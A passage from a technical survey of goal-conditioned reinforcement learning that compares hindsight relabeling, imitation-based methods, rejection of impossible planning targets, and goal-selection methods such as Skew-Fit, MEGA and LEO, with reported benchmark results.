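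Their remedy, normalized imitation, trains a second policy to copy the actions without the goal as an input. This second policy estimates β, so dividing the first policy by it gives a quantity proportional to P(g | s, a). The agent then multiplies its previous policy for each goal by this ratio. In the two-route example, the ratio is half as large for the gamble as for the safe route, so the odds of gambling for G halve in every round, even if the designer commands X just as often.

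The method provably comes close to the optimal policy if it also uses the kind of episode filter used in the proof for the contrastive method, but Eysenbach and colleagues again left the filter out of their main experiments. Normalization improved the median result by a negligible 3% on the benchmark tasks that Ghosh and colleagues had used. The median gain was about 149% on versions with a skewed distribution of actions and about 62% on versions with a skewed distribution of goals. The problem may have gone unnoticed on the standard benchmarks because their goals and actions are nearly uniform.

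*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion for a family of methods that includes GCSL. In these methods, agents receive a command such as "reach g in h steps" and learn by imitation alone. Repeated imitation can't converge to the optimal policy if, in some state with one step left, two goals have no best action in common but every action has some chance of reaching either goal.

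An optimal policy must almost always choose one action for the first goal and a different one for the second. In the formula above, the policies for the two goals come from the same β and differ only through P(g | s, a). If the worse action's chance of reaching a goal is at least 1 − δ times the better action's, reweighting can improve the odds of the better action by a factor of at most 1/(1 − δ). Any further preference would have to come from β, which can't overwhelmingly favor both actions at once. The lemma doesn't cover the two-route example, because the safe route never leads to X, but imitation fails there too.

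Štrupl and colleagues illustrate the lemma with two states and a single step. Each of two actions leads to its own target state with probability α and to the other state otherwise, and the designer commands both states equally often. From a uniform start or from the optimal policy, one round of exact training leaves the agent choosing the right action with probability α. Further rounds change nothing, so the policy in this example settles on the wrong probabilities rather than diverging, despite the word "diverge" in the paper's title. The agent's success rate is then α² + (1 − α)². With α = 0.6 this is 52%, compared with 60% for always choosing the right action. The gap is widest at α = 0.75, where the agent succeeds 62.5% of the time instead of 75%.

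With α = 1, the agent learns the optimal policy, in line with the guarantee for deterministic environments. Štrupl and colleagues acknowledge that practical versions of these methods produce useful results in stochastic environments, but leave open when that happens.

### Imitating lucky rewards

The outcome an agent imitates can be a total reward instead of a state. A Decision Transformer, a sequence model of the kind used for language, predicts the next action from the history and a desired total reward. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that it copies lucky gambles too. In their simplest test, one action always earns a reward of 1. A second earns 1 about half the time but averages −2.5, and the remaining action is also a gamble. The data come from an agent that chooses among the three at random. Of the episodes that earned exactly 1, one-third used the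 second action, so an agent given the command "earn 1" chooses that action one-third of the time and averages −0.17. This is the same fraction as in the first round of the two-route example, for the same reason.

Paster and colleagues prove that an imitator can reliably achieve a commanded outcome from its data only if knowing the outcome doesn't change the probabilities of the next states, given what has happened so far. "This episode earned 1" fails this condition because it implies that the gamble succeeded, while "this episode took an action that earns −2.5 on average" satisfies it.

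ESPER is designed to find labels that carry information about what the agent did but not about its luck. One network sorts episodes into clusters while a second learns to predict the next state from the cluster. Training penalizes clusters that make this prediction easier, which removes information about luck from them. ESPER then replaces each episode's reward with an average for its cluster and trains the imitator on these averages.

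The table gives each method's best average reward, where 1 is the maximum. The tests used three random seeds. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) is a value-based method for fixed datasets.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, opponent with a random weakness | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Simplified 2048 puzzle | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

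CQL solves the gambling task from the same data, so the data contain enough information to avoid the gamble. In the game 2048, increasing the data from 5% to all 5 million steps did not improve the Decision Transformer. The Connect Four result is less certain, since the Decision Transformer's average is no more than 0.2 according to the paper's text. Paster and colleagues tested ESPER only on total rewards. For goal states, the analogous label would be a probability, such as "reaches G half the time".

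### Imitation against Q-learning on the same tasks

Ghosh and colleagues reported that GCSL outperformed value-based methods on several simulated robot tasks. Zhang and Stadie later compared GCSL with HER on five tasks from that work and found that HER mostly did better. Neither method had access to the true reward. HER counted a transition as a success only if its relabeled goal was the next state. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five seeds, with HER using rewards of −1 and 0.

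| Task | GCSL | HER | HER plus imitation | HER plus selective imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 78.3 | 86.4 | 82.9 | 96.3 |
| Lunar lander | 50.0 | 50.8 | 35.3 | 57.6 |
| Pushing | 44.7 | 54.6 | 52.6 | 66.0 |
| Door opening | 19.1 | 83.8 | 76.4 | 88.6 |
| Turning a valve | 16.8 | 20.2 | 16.9 | 27.9 |

Door opening is the only task on which HER's advantage over GCSL is large compared with the variation between seeds. On the lunar lander, HER does worse than GCSL if HER's rewards are 0 and 1. Adding an imitation loss to HER had a more consistent effect, hurting performance on all five tasks. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to detours in the agent's own episodes, which often make them poor examples of how to reach a state several steps away.

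Their selective version, which imitates an action only if the Q-values indicate that it brought the agent closer to the goal by more than a set margin, scored best on every task. The filter removes detours but wouldn't remove gambles that succeed by luck. In the two-route example, a successful gamble puts the agent on G, as close to the goal as it can get, so the agent would imitate it.

### Learning from failure at the commanded goal

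GCSL ignores the fact that an episode missed its commanded goal. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) uses this information in a method called GCSL-NF, for "negative feedback". Its network estimates the probability that an action leads to a goal, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Each episode trains the network twice. For relabeled goals, the target is 1, and a small penalty lowers the estimates for all actions. For the commanded goal, the target measures how close the final state came to it.

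GCSL-NF learns this measure from the agent's own episodes. It trains a second network on pairs of states, which are labeled close if they occurred within about five steps of each other in one episode, and distant if they were further apart or came from different episodes. In a maze, the network can learn that two points on opposite sides of a wall are not close.

On a navigation task with an obstacle, agents trained only on relabeled goals got stuck, agents trained only on commanded goals learned slowly, and agents trained on both did best. Zhang and colleagues also pretrained agents to favor moving right. GCSL-NF recovered from this bias, but GCSL never did, because relabeling turned each rightward episode into a success for a goal on the right. The table shows the average final distance to the goal over five seeds.

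| Task | GCSL-NF | GCSL | HER with DQN | Contrastive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open navigation | 0.085 | 0.187 | 0.066 | 0.065 |
| Navigation with an obstacle | 0.152 | 0.341 | 0.299 | 0.213 |
| Four rooms | 0.495 | 0.781 | 0.658 | 0.668 |
| Pushing, distance of the puck | 0.078 | 0.306 | 0.463 | 0.465 |

The comparison with GCSL is the most informative, because the HER agents received rewards based on straight-line distance, and Andrychowicz and colleagues had found that such rewards hurt HER. In continuous versions of the tasks, GCSL came closer to the goal than GCSL-NF on a simple reaching task, and the contrastive method came closer than GCSL-NF in the four rooms.

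GCSL-NF has no convergence proof, but its targets suggest how it would handle the two-route example. When the agent gambles for G and lands in X, the commanded goal gives a target near 0, which restores a failure that relabeling would have removed. The relabeled copies still contain only successes, so without the penalty on all actions, the estimate for the gamble would settle between 0.5 and 1. The estimate for the safe route would be close to 1, so the agent would choose correctly. However, the penalty has more effect on actions the agent seldom takes, so an agent that had almost stopped using the safe route might underrate it. Zhang and colleagues tested the method with random errors in up to 7.5% of actions, and it kept learning at the lower error rates, but an agent that is navigating can usually correct a wrong step, whereas it can't undo a fall into a trap.

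## Tests on goals and state-goal pairs absent from training

An agent can do well on its training goals and still fail when it gets a new goal, or a familiar goal in an unfamiliar situation. It can fail in three ways. It may not act usefully, like a robot arm that waves about without touching the box it is supposed to move. It may reach a nearby goal it has already achieved instead, for example by pushing the box to the spot on the table below a target in the air. Or it may wrongly estimate that the goal is reachable and head toward a place it can't get to. A success rate counts all three simply as failures. To tell them apart, an experimenter also has to record where the agent ends up and how close it estimated the goal to be.

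### A target in the air

HER's pick-and-place task shows that commanding a goal isn't always enough for an agent to learn to reach it. The box starts on the table and the target is in the air. Until the gripper lifts the box, every achieved goal is a position on the table, so targets in the air appear in training only as commanded goals that the agent fails to reach. Andrychowicz and colleagues could not train any successful policy this way.

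They solved this by recording a single state in which the gripper held the box and starting half the training episodes there. If the fingers stay closed, even random movements from this state carry the box through the air, so relabeling can supply successes for goals in the air. Holding the box then has a high estimated value, which encourages the agent to grasp the box when an episode starts with it on the table.

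Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that they did not need the recorded state if the target was sometimes on the table and sometimes in the air. A likely reason is that the agent can push the box to targets on the table, so it learns to bring the gripper to the box. An arm that handles the box often will sometimes pick it up by accident.

On the bit-flipping problem, what the network learned from achieved goals carried over to new ones. That didn't happen with the robot arm, probably because pushing a box teaches an agent little about grasping it. A footnote reports that the agent failed to act usefully but gives no measurements, so the arm may have ignored the box or pushed it to a point below the target.

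### Pairs that no single episode connects

A goal that the agent has often achieved can also be difficult if the agent has never reached it from its current state. In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) study state-goal pairs in which the state and the goal both appear in the training data, but never in the same episode.

A five-state example uses data from two policies. One goes from state 2 to state 3 and then somewhere other than state 4. The other reaches state 3 without passing through state 2, then continues to state 4. The data contain both steps of the route from state 2 to state 4, but no episode includes both, and more episodes from the same policies would not change that.

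Ghugare and colleagues compare these data with the pooled policy β, which copies the recorded actions without taking the goal as input. If each original policy accounts for half the visits to state 3, the pooled policy goes on to state 4 half the time, even when it arrives from state 2. It visits each state as often overall as the two original policies do, but it produces the pair (2, 4), which they never produce. Ghugare and colleagues call success on such pairs combinatorial generalization and measure it by comparing an agent's performance on the pooled policy's pairs with its performance on the pairs in the data.

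An imitator has no examples to copy for the pair (2, 4). By the formula in the previous section, it weights each action a in state 2 by P(4 | 2, a)/P(4 | 2), and both probabilities are 0. Q-learning can combine the two steps, as it does in the corridor when episodes are short. This works only if a commanded goal or the random rule supplies state 4 as the goal for the step from 2 to 3.

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether imitators can combine parts of different episodes. Ghugare and colleagues found that the usual test datasets, D4RL, could not settle the question because they contained state-goal pairs that were supposed to be unseen. They built new datasets without those pairs, and both the Decision Transformer and RvS, a simpler imitator, failed on them even with abundant data.

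Ghugare and colleagues created extra training examples to help the imitators. Their method takes an example with goal g, finds a recorded state close to g in another episode, and replaces g with a state from later in that episode. In the five-state example, the step from 2 to 3 with goal 3 becomes the same step with goal 4. On ten environments, some with images as input, this improved the imitators' generalization by up to a factor of 2.5. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) instead adds an estimate of the probability of reaching the goal, which the imitator then tries to maximize.

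Creating new examples requires a measure of distance, and a poor measure can produce false examples. In the corridor with the one-way door, cells 4 and 5 are neighbors. If the method treats them as the same place, it can join an episode in which the agent walks left from cell 7 to cell 5 to one in which it walks left from cell 4 to cell 2. The agent would then learn to walk left from cell 7 to get to cell 2, which is impossible.

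When the ordinary imitators in these tests fail, it is because they choose actions that don't reach the goal. They can't misjudge whether a goal is reachable, because they don't estimate it. Ghugare and colleagues measure performance by the success rate, so an agent that stopped at a familiar goal along the way would count as a failure, just like one that wandered.

### Moving boxes to the opposite quarter

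Ghugare and colleagues argue against expecting larger models to close this gap. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, are more optimistic about agents that learn a critic. They note that a fly in a room rarely crosses its own path, unlike an ant on a sheet of paper. In realistic tasks, two episodes may never reach exactly the same state, so even Q-learning relies on the network to treat similar states alike.

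The test uses a grid without walls, where the agent carries boxes until their arrangement matches the goal. In one version, all the boxes start in one quarter of the grid, and the agent trains on moving them to an adjacent quarter. It is then tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With enough training, the agent has seen every starting arrangement and every goal arrangement, but never this combination of the two.

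In another version, some boxes are already on their targets at the start of each training episode, but none are at the start of the test. For example, an agent might practice moving two boxes out of three and then have to move all three.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues compared temporal-difference and Monte Carlo methods. Temporal-difference methods, such as Q-learning, update an estimate from the estimate for the next state. Monte Carlo methods, such as the contrastive critic, learn only from what followed in the same episode. The Monte Carlo methods did well when the test required moving more boxes than in training, often about as well as temporal-difference methods, even though learning only within episodes might be expected to make them fail on new combinations. Larger critics helped both families, and network size mattered much more than the choice of family.

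The diagonal test was harder, and performance fell quickly as the number of boxes grew, because the agent could end up in arrangements it never saw in training. Three boxes on a 4 × 4 grid have 560 possible arrangements, but an agent that only moves boxes between adjacent quarters in training sees at most 208 of them. If it then carries one box straight to the opposite quarter and leaves two behind, it creates an arrangement it hasn't seen. It could avoid this by first moving all the boxes to an adjacent quarter, but nothing in training rewards that detour. Even temporal-difference methods sometimes failed when their route led through unfamiliar states.

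These results are consistent with Ghugare and colleagues' proof that an imitator has no guarantee of success on unseen pairs. A network may still succeed on these pairs if the task is regular, and carrying a box from one quarter of the grid to the next is much the same task everywhere. The experiments also differ, because Ghugare and colleagues trained imitators on fixed datasets, while Bortkiewicz and colleagues trained critics on data the agents collected themselves.

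The agent in the box task can undo every move, so it can't fail by mistaking an impossible goal for a possible one. It may still fail by acting uselessly, or by reaching a nearby goal instead and leaving the boxes in an adjacent quarter. A success rate would not distinguish these failures, because success requires moving every box to its target.

### Planners that aim for impossible targets

Some goals are impossible, and an agent that can't recognize them may waste an episode on one. The most detailed study of this problem is Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), *Identifying and Addressing Delusions for Target-Directed Decision Making*, later revised and expanded as *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*. It examines agents that set intermediate goals, called targets, while they plan. One network, the generator, proposes targets, and another, the estimator, estimates how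 far away they are. Both learn from relabeled transitions.

A proposed target can be reachable, unreachable from every state, or unreachable only from the present state. A cell surrounded by deadly traps is unreachable from every state, and so is an imagined picture of the grid with no agent in it. The agent could have reached the third kind of target earlier, or from a different start.

The main test is the sword-and-shield game mentioned earlier. The agent crosses a grid scattered with lava, which ends the episode on contact. It receives a reward only if it collects both the sword and the shield and then reaches a monster guarding a treasure. The agent is always in one of four conditions: with neither item, only the sword, only the shield, or both. Since it can never put either item down, 7 of the 16 ways to pair a present condition with a target condition are impossible, such as going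 from "both" to "only the sword".

Zhao and colleagues tested two planning agents. Skipper builds a graph of the current state and proposed targets, with estimated distances between them, and searches it for the best route. LEAP searches for a good sequence of up to three intermediate targets by repeatedly changing 512 candidate sequences and keeping the best.

Both searches favor targets that look closer than they are. Suppose the true route to the treasure takes 20 steps, but the estimator puts an impossible target 3 steps from both the agent and the treasure. The route through that target appears to take 6 steps, so the planner chooses it. Impossible targets can cause trouble even when they are rare. If one proposal in 20 is impossible, a set of 30 independent proposals contains at least one about 79% of the time. LEAP is particularly vulnerable because one impossible target ruins the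 whole sequence, whereas Skipper can switch to another target.

This is the third kind of failure, in which the agent wrongly judges the goal reachable. Zhao and colleagues could measure it directly because the grids are small. A 12 × 12 grid with four conditions has at most 576 states, so a program can calculate the true distances between them and compare those with the estimates.

Each agent trained for 1.5 million steps on 50 fixed grids, with 20 random seeds. Training episodes could begin in any state that didn't end the game. The test used 20 new grids at each of four lava densities, two below and two above the training density, and the agent started far from the monster with neither item. LEAP's test used 8 × 8 grids because it failed too often on 12 × 12 grids for a useful comparison.

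### A distribution over steps

Zhao and colleagues' estimator can learn that a target is unreachable because it outputs a histogram of distances. Bin 1 holds the probability of reaching the target in one step, bin 2 the probability of reaching it in two, and so on. The last bin holds the probability of taking 16 or more steps or never arriving.

Each transition from s to s′ supplies an update. If s′ satisfies the goal, the update puts all the probability in bin 1. Otherwise, the estimator takes its histogram for s′ and moves the probability in each bin up by one bin, because the agent has used one step to reach s′. Probability already in the last bin stays there.

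The agent never reaches an impossible target, so the probability can only move toward higher bins. In a table with a learning rate of 1, at most 15 full rounds of updates would move all of it into the last bin. The estimator then treats the target like one 20 steps away, but this matters less than it seems because a planner can reach a distant goal through a series of nearer targets.

However, training can correct the histogram only if it pairs the current state with the impossible target. The future rule never does this, and the episode rule does it only when both occurred in the same episode. Many episodes are short because lava is dense and training episodes can start anywhere, including with the sword already in hand.

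### Mixing three sources of targets

Zhao and colleagues therefore added targets from two other sources and first tested each source alone with Skipper. They always trained the generator using only the future rule, so that it would learn to propose reachable targets.

| Source of the estimator's targets | What it adds | Result when used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Same episode | Accurate distances to nearby, possible targets | Large errors on both kinds of impossible target, and mediocre success on new grids |
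| Any episode on the same grid | Distant targets, and failures for targets impossible from the present state | Poor estimates at short distances, and the lowest success |
| The generator's own proposals | Failures for targets impossible anywhere | Poor estimates for possible targets, and low success |

The mixture recommended for general use takes 50% of its targets from the same episode and 25% from any episode on the same grid, and the other 25% are generated. It draws targets from the first two sources in a 2:1 ratio, then replaces a quarter of them at random with generated targets.

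Mixtures worked much better than any single source. They kept most of the accuracy on possible targets and reduced the errors on impossible ones, and the agents succeeded more often on new grids. On the sword-and-shield game, adding targets from other episodes helped Skipper most, because its main problem was targets that had become impossible. In a simpler game where the agent starts with both items, possible targets cannot become impossible, and adding generated targets helped most.

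Zhao and colleagues plot the errors and the rates of impossible choices as curves, without listing the numbers. In the 2024 version, Skipper's error curves have 95% confidence intervals, but its curves for impossible choices have only 50% intervals, because wider ones overlapped too much to read. The evidence that the mixtures improved the estimates is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much they changed the agent's choices.

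Better recognition of impossible targets may not be the only reason LEAP succeeded more often. Many generated targets are possible, and adding generated targets made LEAP's estimates for possible targets more accurate. LEAP succeeded most often with a mixture of same-episode and generated targets, although mixtures with targets from other episodes left fewer temporarily impossible targets in its plans. Zhao and colleagues think the likely reason is the better estimates for possible targets.

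Skipper also estimates the distance from each target to the others, and this kind of training can't directly correct the estimates that start from an impossible state, such as the distance from that state to the treasure. A transition can have an impossible state as its target, but no recorded transition starts in one. These estimates shouldn't matter if the estimator learns that the agent can't reach the impossible state.

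### Separating the labels from the evaluator

The two versions of the study change the agents in different ways. In the 2024 version, Zhao and colleagues changed only the targets used to train the agents' existing estimators. They added no new network, so the improvement in that version must come from the labels.

The 2025 version adds a separate network, the evaluator, which rejects targets it classifies as infeasible. The evaluator uses the histogram and trains on the three-way mixture by default. Comparing Skipper with and without it therefore changes both the network and the labels, but the appendix also compares evaluators that differ only in their labels. Skipper pursued targets that were impossible anywhere less often when the evaluator had trained on more generated targets. Training on more targets from other episodes had the same effect for targets that were impossible from Skipper's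 present state.

Together, the two versions suggest that an agent learns from the labels to recognize impossible targets. An evaluator trained only on targets from the same episode would probably fail on the same targets as the original estimator. The separate network is still useful because it can be added to an agent that has no way to reject targets. In the doctoral thesis that includes this work, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) concludes that most planning agents "blindly trust the targets they hallucinate".

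One such agent is Dyna, which learns partly from imagined transitions. Zhao and colleagues had the evaluator cancel an update whenever it estimated less than a 5% chance that the imagined next state could be reached in one step. This significantly improved Dyna's performance on the simpler grid game.

They also tested the evaluator with random walks, so that a better policy couldn't improve the data. They counted a target as reached if the agent came within one step of it. An evaluator trained with both extra sources still had smaller errors on all three kinds of target.

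The results outside grids are weaker. When Zhao and colleagues added the evaluator to DreamerV2, an agent that learns from imagined sequences, the gains were negligible on Atari games with 100,000 steps of experience. They suspect that DreamerV2's internal descriptions of states were still changing too much for the evaluator to learn from them, but they lacked the computing power to run longer tests.

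Training on generated targets may also teach the evaluator to reject targets that the agent could achieve but hasn't yet. As with the unpulled lever in the corridor, such a target produces the same failures as an impossible one. This problem wouldn't show up in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, where episodes started all over each grid and the agent took about 30,000 steps on each one, or more than 50 per state. The agent had probably visited nearly every possible state, so a target with no successes was almost certainly impossible. The problem could arise in a larger environment, where many possible goals remain unreached.

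## Experiments that train on goals beyond those achieved

Zhao and colleagues added goals to training so that an estimator would learn which ones to reject. Other researchers add goals so that the agent learns to reach more goals. Some change the commanded goals, which alters where the agent goes and therefore which states it can record. Others change only the goals they attach to stored transitions. A method from 2026 changes how many goals a recorded state counts as achieving.

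### Commanding rarely achieved goals

An agent that picks practice goals at random from its own past states mostly practices what it already does often. *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) corrects this by giving rare states more weight.

1. Command goals drawn from a generative model q, a network that estimates how common each state is and can produce new samples. Record the states the agent reaches.
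2. Give each recorded state s the weight q(s)^α, where α is a negative number, usually between −1 and 0.
3. Resample the recorded states in proportion to their weights, and refit q to the result.

If q matches the true frequencies p(s), each state's new share is proportional to p(s) · p(s)^α = p(s)^(1+α). Suppose an agent starts in cell 0 of the corridor and has recorded 100 states, none beyond cell 3.

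| Cell | Recorded visits | Share with α = −0.5 | Share with α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 56.25% | 25% |
| 1 | 9 | 18.75% | 25% |
| 2 | 9 | 18.75% | 25% |
| 3 | 1 | 6.25% | 25% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Cell 4 has zero probability of being chosen as a goal at any α, because there is no recorded visit to reweight. Reweighting can still help the agent reach cell 4 by sending it to cell 3 more often. Suppose the agent can walk reliably to any cell it has visited, and takes one random step when it arrives. Without reweighting, it heads for cell 3 in 1% of episodes and so enters cell 4 in 0.5% of them. With α = −1, it enters cell 4 in 12.5%. After the first visit, cell 4 is in the goal support and the agent can practice reaching it. If a wall separated cells 3 and 4, the support would not grow, however often the agent went to cell 3.

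A fitted q can also generate states that are not in the recorded data, so the commanded goals may go slightly beyond what the agent has reached. Sampling goals from the reweighted records instead prevents this, and Pong and colleagues found that both options performed well.

Pong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the goal distribution converges to a uniform one over all valid states. The proof assumes that every valid state already has some chance of occurring in each round. They justify this with random actions and an environment in which every state can be reached from every other, which isn't true of the environment with the one-way door. The theorem therefore shows that reweighting evens out the distribution over states that can already occur, but exploration is still needed to add new ones. The proof also assumes that the states the agent reaches are at least as varied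 as its goals. This assumption is needed because an agent that ignored its goals could stay in one place.

Skew-Fit was the only tested method to make significant progress in a simulated labyrinth with a four-legged robot. The others, including HER, mostly set goals near the start. A real robot arm using Skew-Fit learned to open a door from camera images without a task reward. It opened the door occasionally after three hours and almost every time after five and a half, while the same learner without Skew-Fit began to open it only after five hours. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the commanded goals, because Pong and colleagues also used the reweighted goals for relabeling. A simulated pickup task gives more direct evidence. The robot lifted the object more and more often during exploration with Skew-Fit, but at a nearly constant rate with most other methods.

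### Going to the edge of the achieved goals

Even a uniform choice among past goals sends the agent mostly to familiar territory once that territory is large. Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, therefore command the rarest goal they can find. Their method, MEGA, draws 100 candidates from the record of achieved goals, removes those with low estimated values, and commands

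g = argmin p̂(gᵢ),

where p̂ is an estimate of how densely the achieved goals lie around each candidate. When the agent arrives, it acts more randomly, so that it explores from there.

In the corridor example, 100 independent draws include cell 3 with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. So if no candidate is removed, MEGA commands cell 3 in about 63% of episodes, compared with 25% under Skew-Fit with α = −1. If the agent takes one random step on arrival, it enters cell 4 in about 32% of episodes.

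When the designer wants the agent to achieve particular goals, a variant called OMEGA gradually switches to them. It commands a desired goal with probability 1/max(D − 3, 1), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the desired goals and the achieved ones. D is infinite until the agent has achieved every desired goal, so the probability starts at 0. It is 1/5 when D is 8, and reaches 1 when D falls to 4.

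Pitis and colleagues tested MEGA and OMEGA, using HER to relabel, on four tasks that HER could not solve with the designer's goals alone. One was the pick-and-place task with every target at least 20 cm in the air, where relabeling had failed before because the box never left the table. Telling the agent to aim for positions it had rarely achieved solved this task without a recorded grasp to start from. In a separate test, HER could no longer lift the box in reasonable time as the target height increased, but OMEGA still could. In a point maze, MEGA and OMEGA learned almost 100 times faster than the best earlier method, and choosing evenly among past goals did not solve the maze within a million steps. Each of these methods was trained only three times, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

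Pitis and colleagues also tested maximum entropy-based prioritization, an earlier method that favors rare goals when selecting stored experience for training, but not when choosing which goals the agent should pursue. Adding it to HER brought some success on the pick-and-place task and none in the point maze. They explain that reweighting stored experience can't add goals outside the set already achieved, so the agent has to rely on the network's generalization when the desired goals are far from that set.

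Commanding a rare goal more often should also reduce hindsight bias somewhat, as in the two-route example, although these experiments do not test that.

MEGA assumes that its candidates are achievable and that distances between goals are meaningful, as they are for positions in a maze. On a two-block stacking task, its performance began to break down after about five million steps because the table had no walls and the agent started to pursue positions beyond the edge. OMEGA avoided this by moving on to the designer's goals. Pitis and colleagues warn that an agent that sets its own goals without constraints may choose unsafe ones.

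### Goals from a generator

When goals are camera images, even listing the possible goals is difficult, because most arrays of pixels show nothing real. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) introduced RIG, a method that generates goals instead. RIG trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each recorded image into a short vector and reconstructs the image from it. It then fits a simple distribution, called the prior, to these vectors. A random draw from the prior usually corresponds to a plausible scene. RIG gives the agent such draws as practice goals, and makes fresh draws to relabel transitions when it trains the value function.

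A plausible scene may still be unreachable. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) points out that drawing goals from the prior treats every recorded state as reachable at any time. In the corridor, RIG would propose cell 2 to an agent in cell 7. Later methods account for the agent's current surroundings when generating a goal, but *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) calls this only a partial solution, because the generator still doesn't model physics explicitly.

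An impossible goal does more harm as a command than as a label, because the command uses up an episode. With a sparse reward, the label adds a correct example of failure, which is why Zhao and colleagues trained on generated targets. But RIG's reward is not sparse: Pong and colleagues describe it as the log-probability of the goal given the state, so a state that resembles the goal earns more than one that doesn't. An agent with an impossible goal would then learn to approach the reachable state that most resembles it, and its value estimates would not all fall to the same minimum.

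Goals drawn from the prior, like the separately drawn goals in δ-DQN and USHER, do not depend on what the stored action led to, so unlike HER's labels, they should carry no hindsight bias. For RIG, this is inferred rather than shown by experiment.

### Goals from a predicted future

HER takes its labels from old episodes, which an earlier and often worse policy produced. *MapGo* (2021) replaces them with predictions of where the current policy would go. It trains a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the present state and action. To relabel a stored transition from s to s′, it starts the model at s′, runs the current policy in it for a random number of steps, and labels the transition with the goal achieved at the end. When the horizon is too long for the model to predict well, *MapGo* uses HER's future rule instead.

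In a simple navigation task, the agent had to cross a square from one corner to a target in the opposite corner. As the policy improved, the predicted labels for the same old episodes moved toward the target, whereas HER could only use points along the old paths as labels. Over five seeds, the agent learned faster with predicted labels than with HER.

The full method also trains on simulated transitions from the model. On a task where a four-legged robot walks to varied targets, the method reached a success rate of about 95% after 200,000 steps, compared with about 40% for OMEGA. Most of that gain came from the simulated transitions, though predicted labels alone still did much better than HER.

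Predicted goals depend on the outcome because the prediction starts from the real next state. In the two-route example, a model that starts in the trap predicts the trap, so a failed gamble still never becomes an example for G. Starting the model at s and having it predict the result of the action as well would make the label independent of the real outcome. Half of the failed gambles and half of the successful ones would then have the label G, and the estimate would settle at the correct 0.5. Even an inaccurate model would avoid hindsight bias, because its errors would change which goals come up without making them depend on the real outcome.

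A poor model harms learning in other ways. On the box-pushing task, the dynamics model's loss diverged and *MapGo* performed badly. The paper attributes this to contact, since a tiny movement can determine whether the gripper touches the box. Even on other tasks, the method needs a model that is accurate for at least the length of its predictions.

### Learning about every goal at once

Choosing labels is unnecessary if training can use all of them, as Kaelbling's algorithm did in 1993. The obstacle was the amount of computation required, which methods since 2018 have tried to reduce. In 2018, Veeriah and colleagues processed states and goals in separate parts of the network, so that the computation for one state could be reused for many goals. Q-Map, also from 2018, used a single image-processing network to produce values for every position on a screen. Learning Everything all at Once (LEO),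 a method by Matthews and colleagues, extends the Q-Map approach to any finite list of goals.

An ordinary goal-conditioned network receives a state and a goal and returns one value for each action. LEO's network receives only the state and returns a table with a row for each goal and a column for each action. After a transition from s to s′ under action a, training minimizes

L = Σ_g [ r_g(s′) + γ max_b Q_g(s′, b) − Q_g(s, a) ]²,

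where the sum runs over every goal on the list. One pass through the network supplies all the values, and the commanded goal appears nowhere in the formula. To pursue a goal, the agent looks up its row and takes the action with the highest value.

Matthews and colleagues tested LEO on Craftax, a game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and descends through a dungeon. The game generates a new world for every episode, so they defined goals as conditions, such as holding four pieces of wood or standing to the left of a furnace, instead of exact states. The full game has 512 goals, and the simpler Craftax-Classic has 136. Updating all 512 made training only 34% slower than updating one. Copying each transition 512 times with different labels was 264 times slower than LEO.

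On the full game, LEO had a higher average success rate than the same learning algorithm with or without HER, and than PPO, a common method that learned only from commanded goals. Most episodes missed their commanded goal, which left those methods with little to learn from, but LEO could learn from whatever else happened. PPO did better than LEO on smaller subsets of the goals, but its lead disappeared as more goals were added. On Craftax-Classic, LEO did worse than HER.

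The average also hides that LEO made progress on hard goals the other methods seldom reached, but often did worse on easy ones. Matthews and colleagues think it did worse on easy goals because the network never receives the commanded goal, so it has to work out values for the whole list of goals at every step and can't devote its capacity to the commanded one.

### LEO as a teacher

Their solution, Dual LEO, trains an ordinary goal-conditioned network alongside LEO on the same experience. In one version, the agent acts on a weighted sum of the two,

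0.3 · Q_LEO + 0.7 · Q_ordinary.

Suppose the agent has sometimes collected coal by accident, but never when coal was the commanded goal. The ordinary network updates only on commanded goals, so its values for coal are close to 0 for every action, and LEO's rough estimates determine what the agent does. With these estimates, the agent occasionally collects coal on command, which gives the ordinary network its first successes to learn from. As the ordinary network's values for coal grow, they begin to determine the agent's actions instead.

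In the training curves for collecting one piece of coal, for example, LEO learned the goal first but never performed it well, and the ordinary network then overtook it. Without LEO, the ordinary network did not learn this goal. Similarly, at an early checkpoint on Craftax-Classic, only the LEO part could achieve the nine goals with the lowest non-zero success rates.

Another version trains the ordinary network with PPO and adds a penalty when the network's policy departs from the action LEO ranks highest. This version had the best final average on both games. The table shows the weighted-sum version's success rates on some goals in the full game after a billion steps, averaged over five seeds.

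| Goal | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Hold one piece of wood | 100% |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 87% |
| Hold one piece of coal | 57% |
| Hold two pieces of coal | 23% |
| Reach dungeon level 1 | 20% |
| Hold one piece of iron | 1% |
| Make a diamond pickaxe | 0% |

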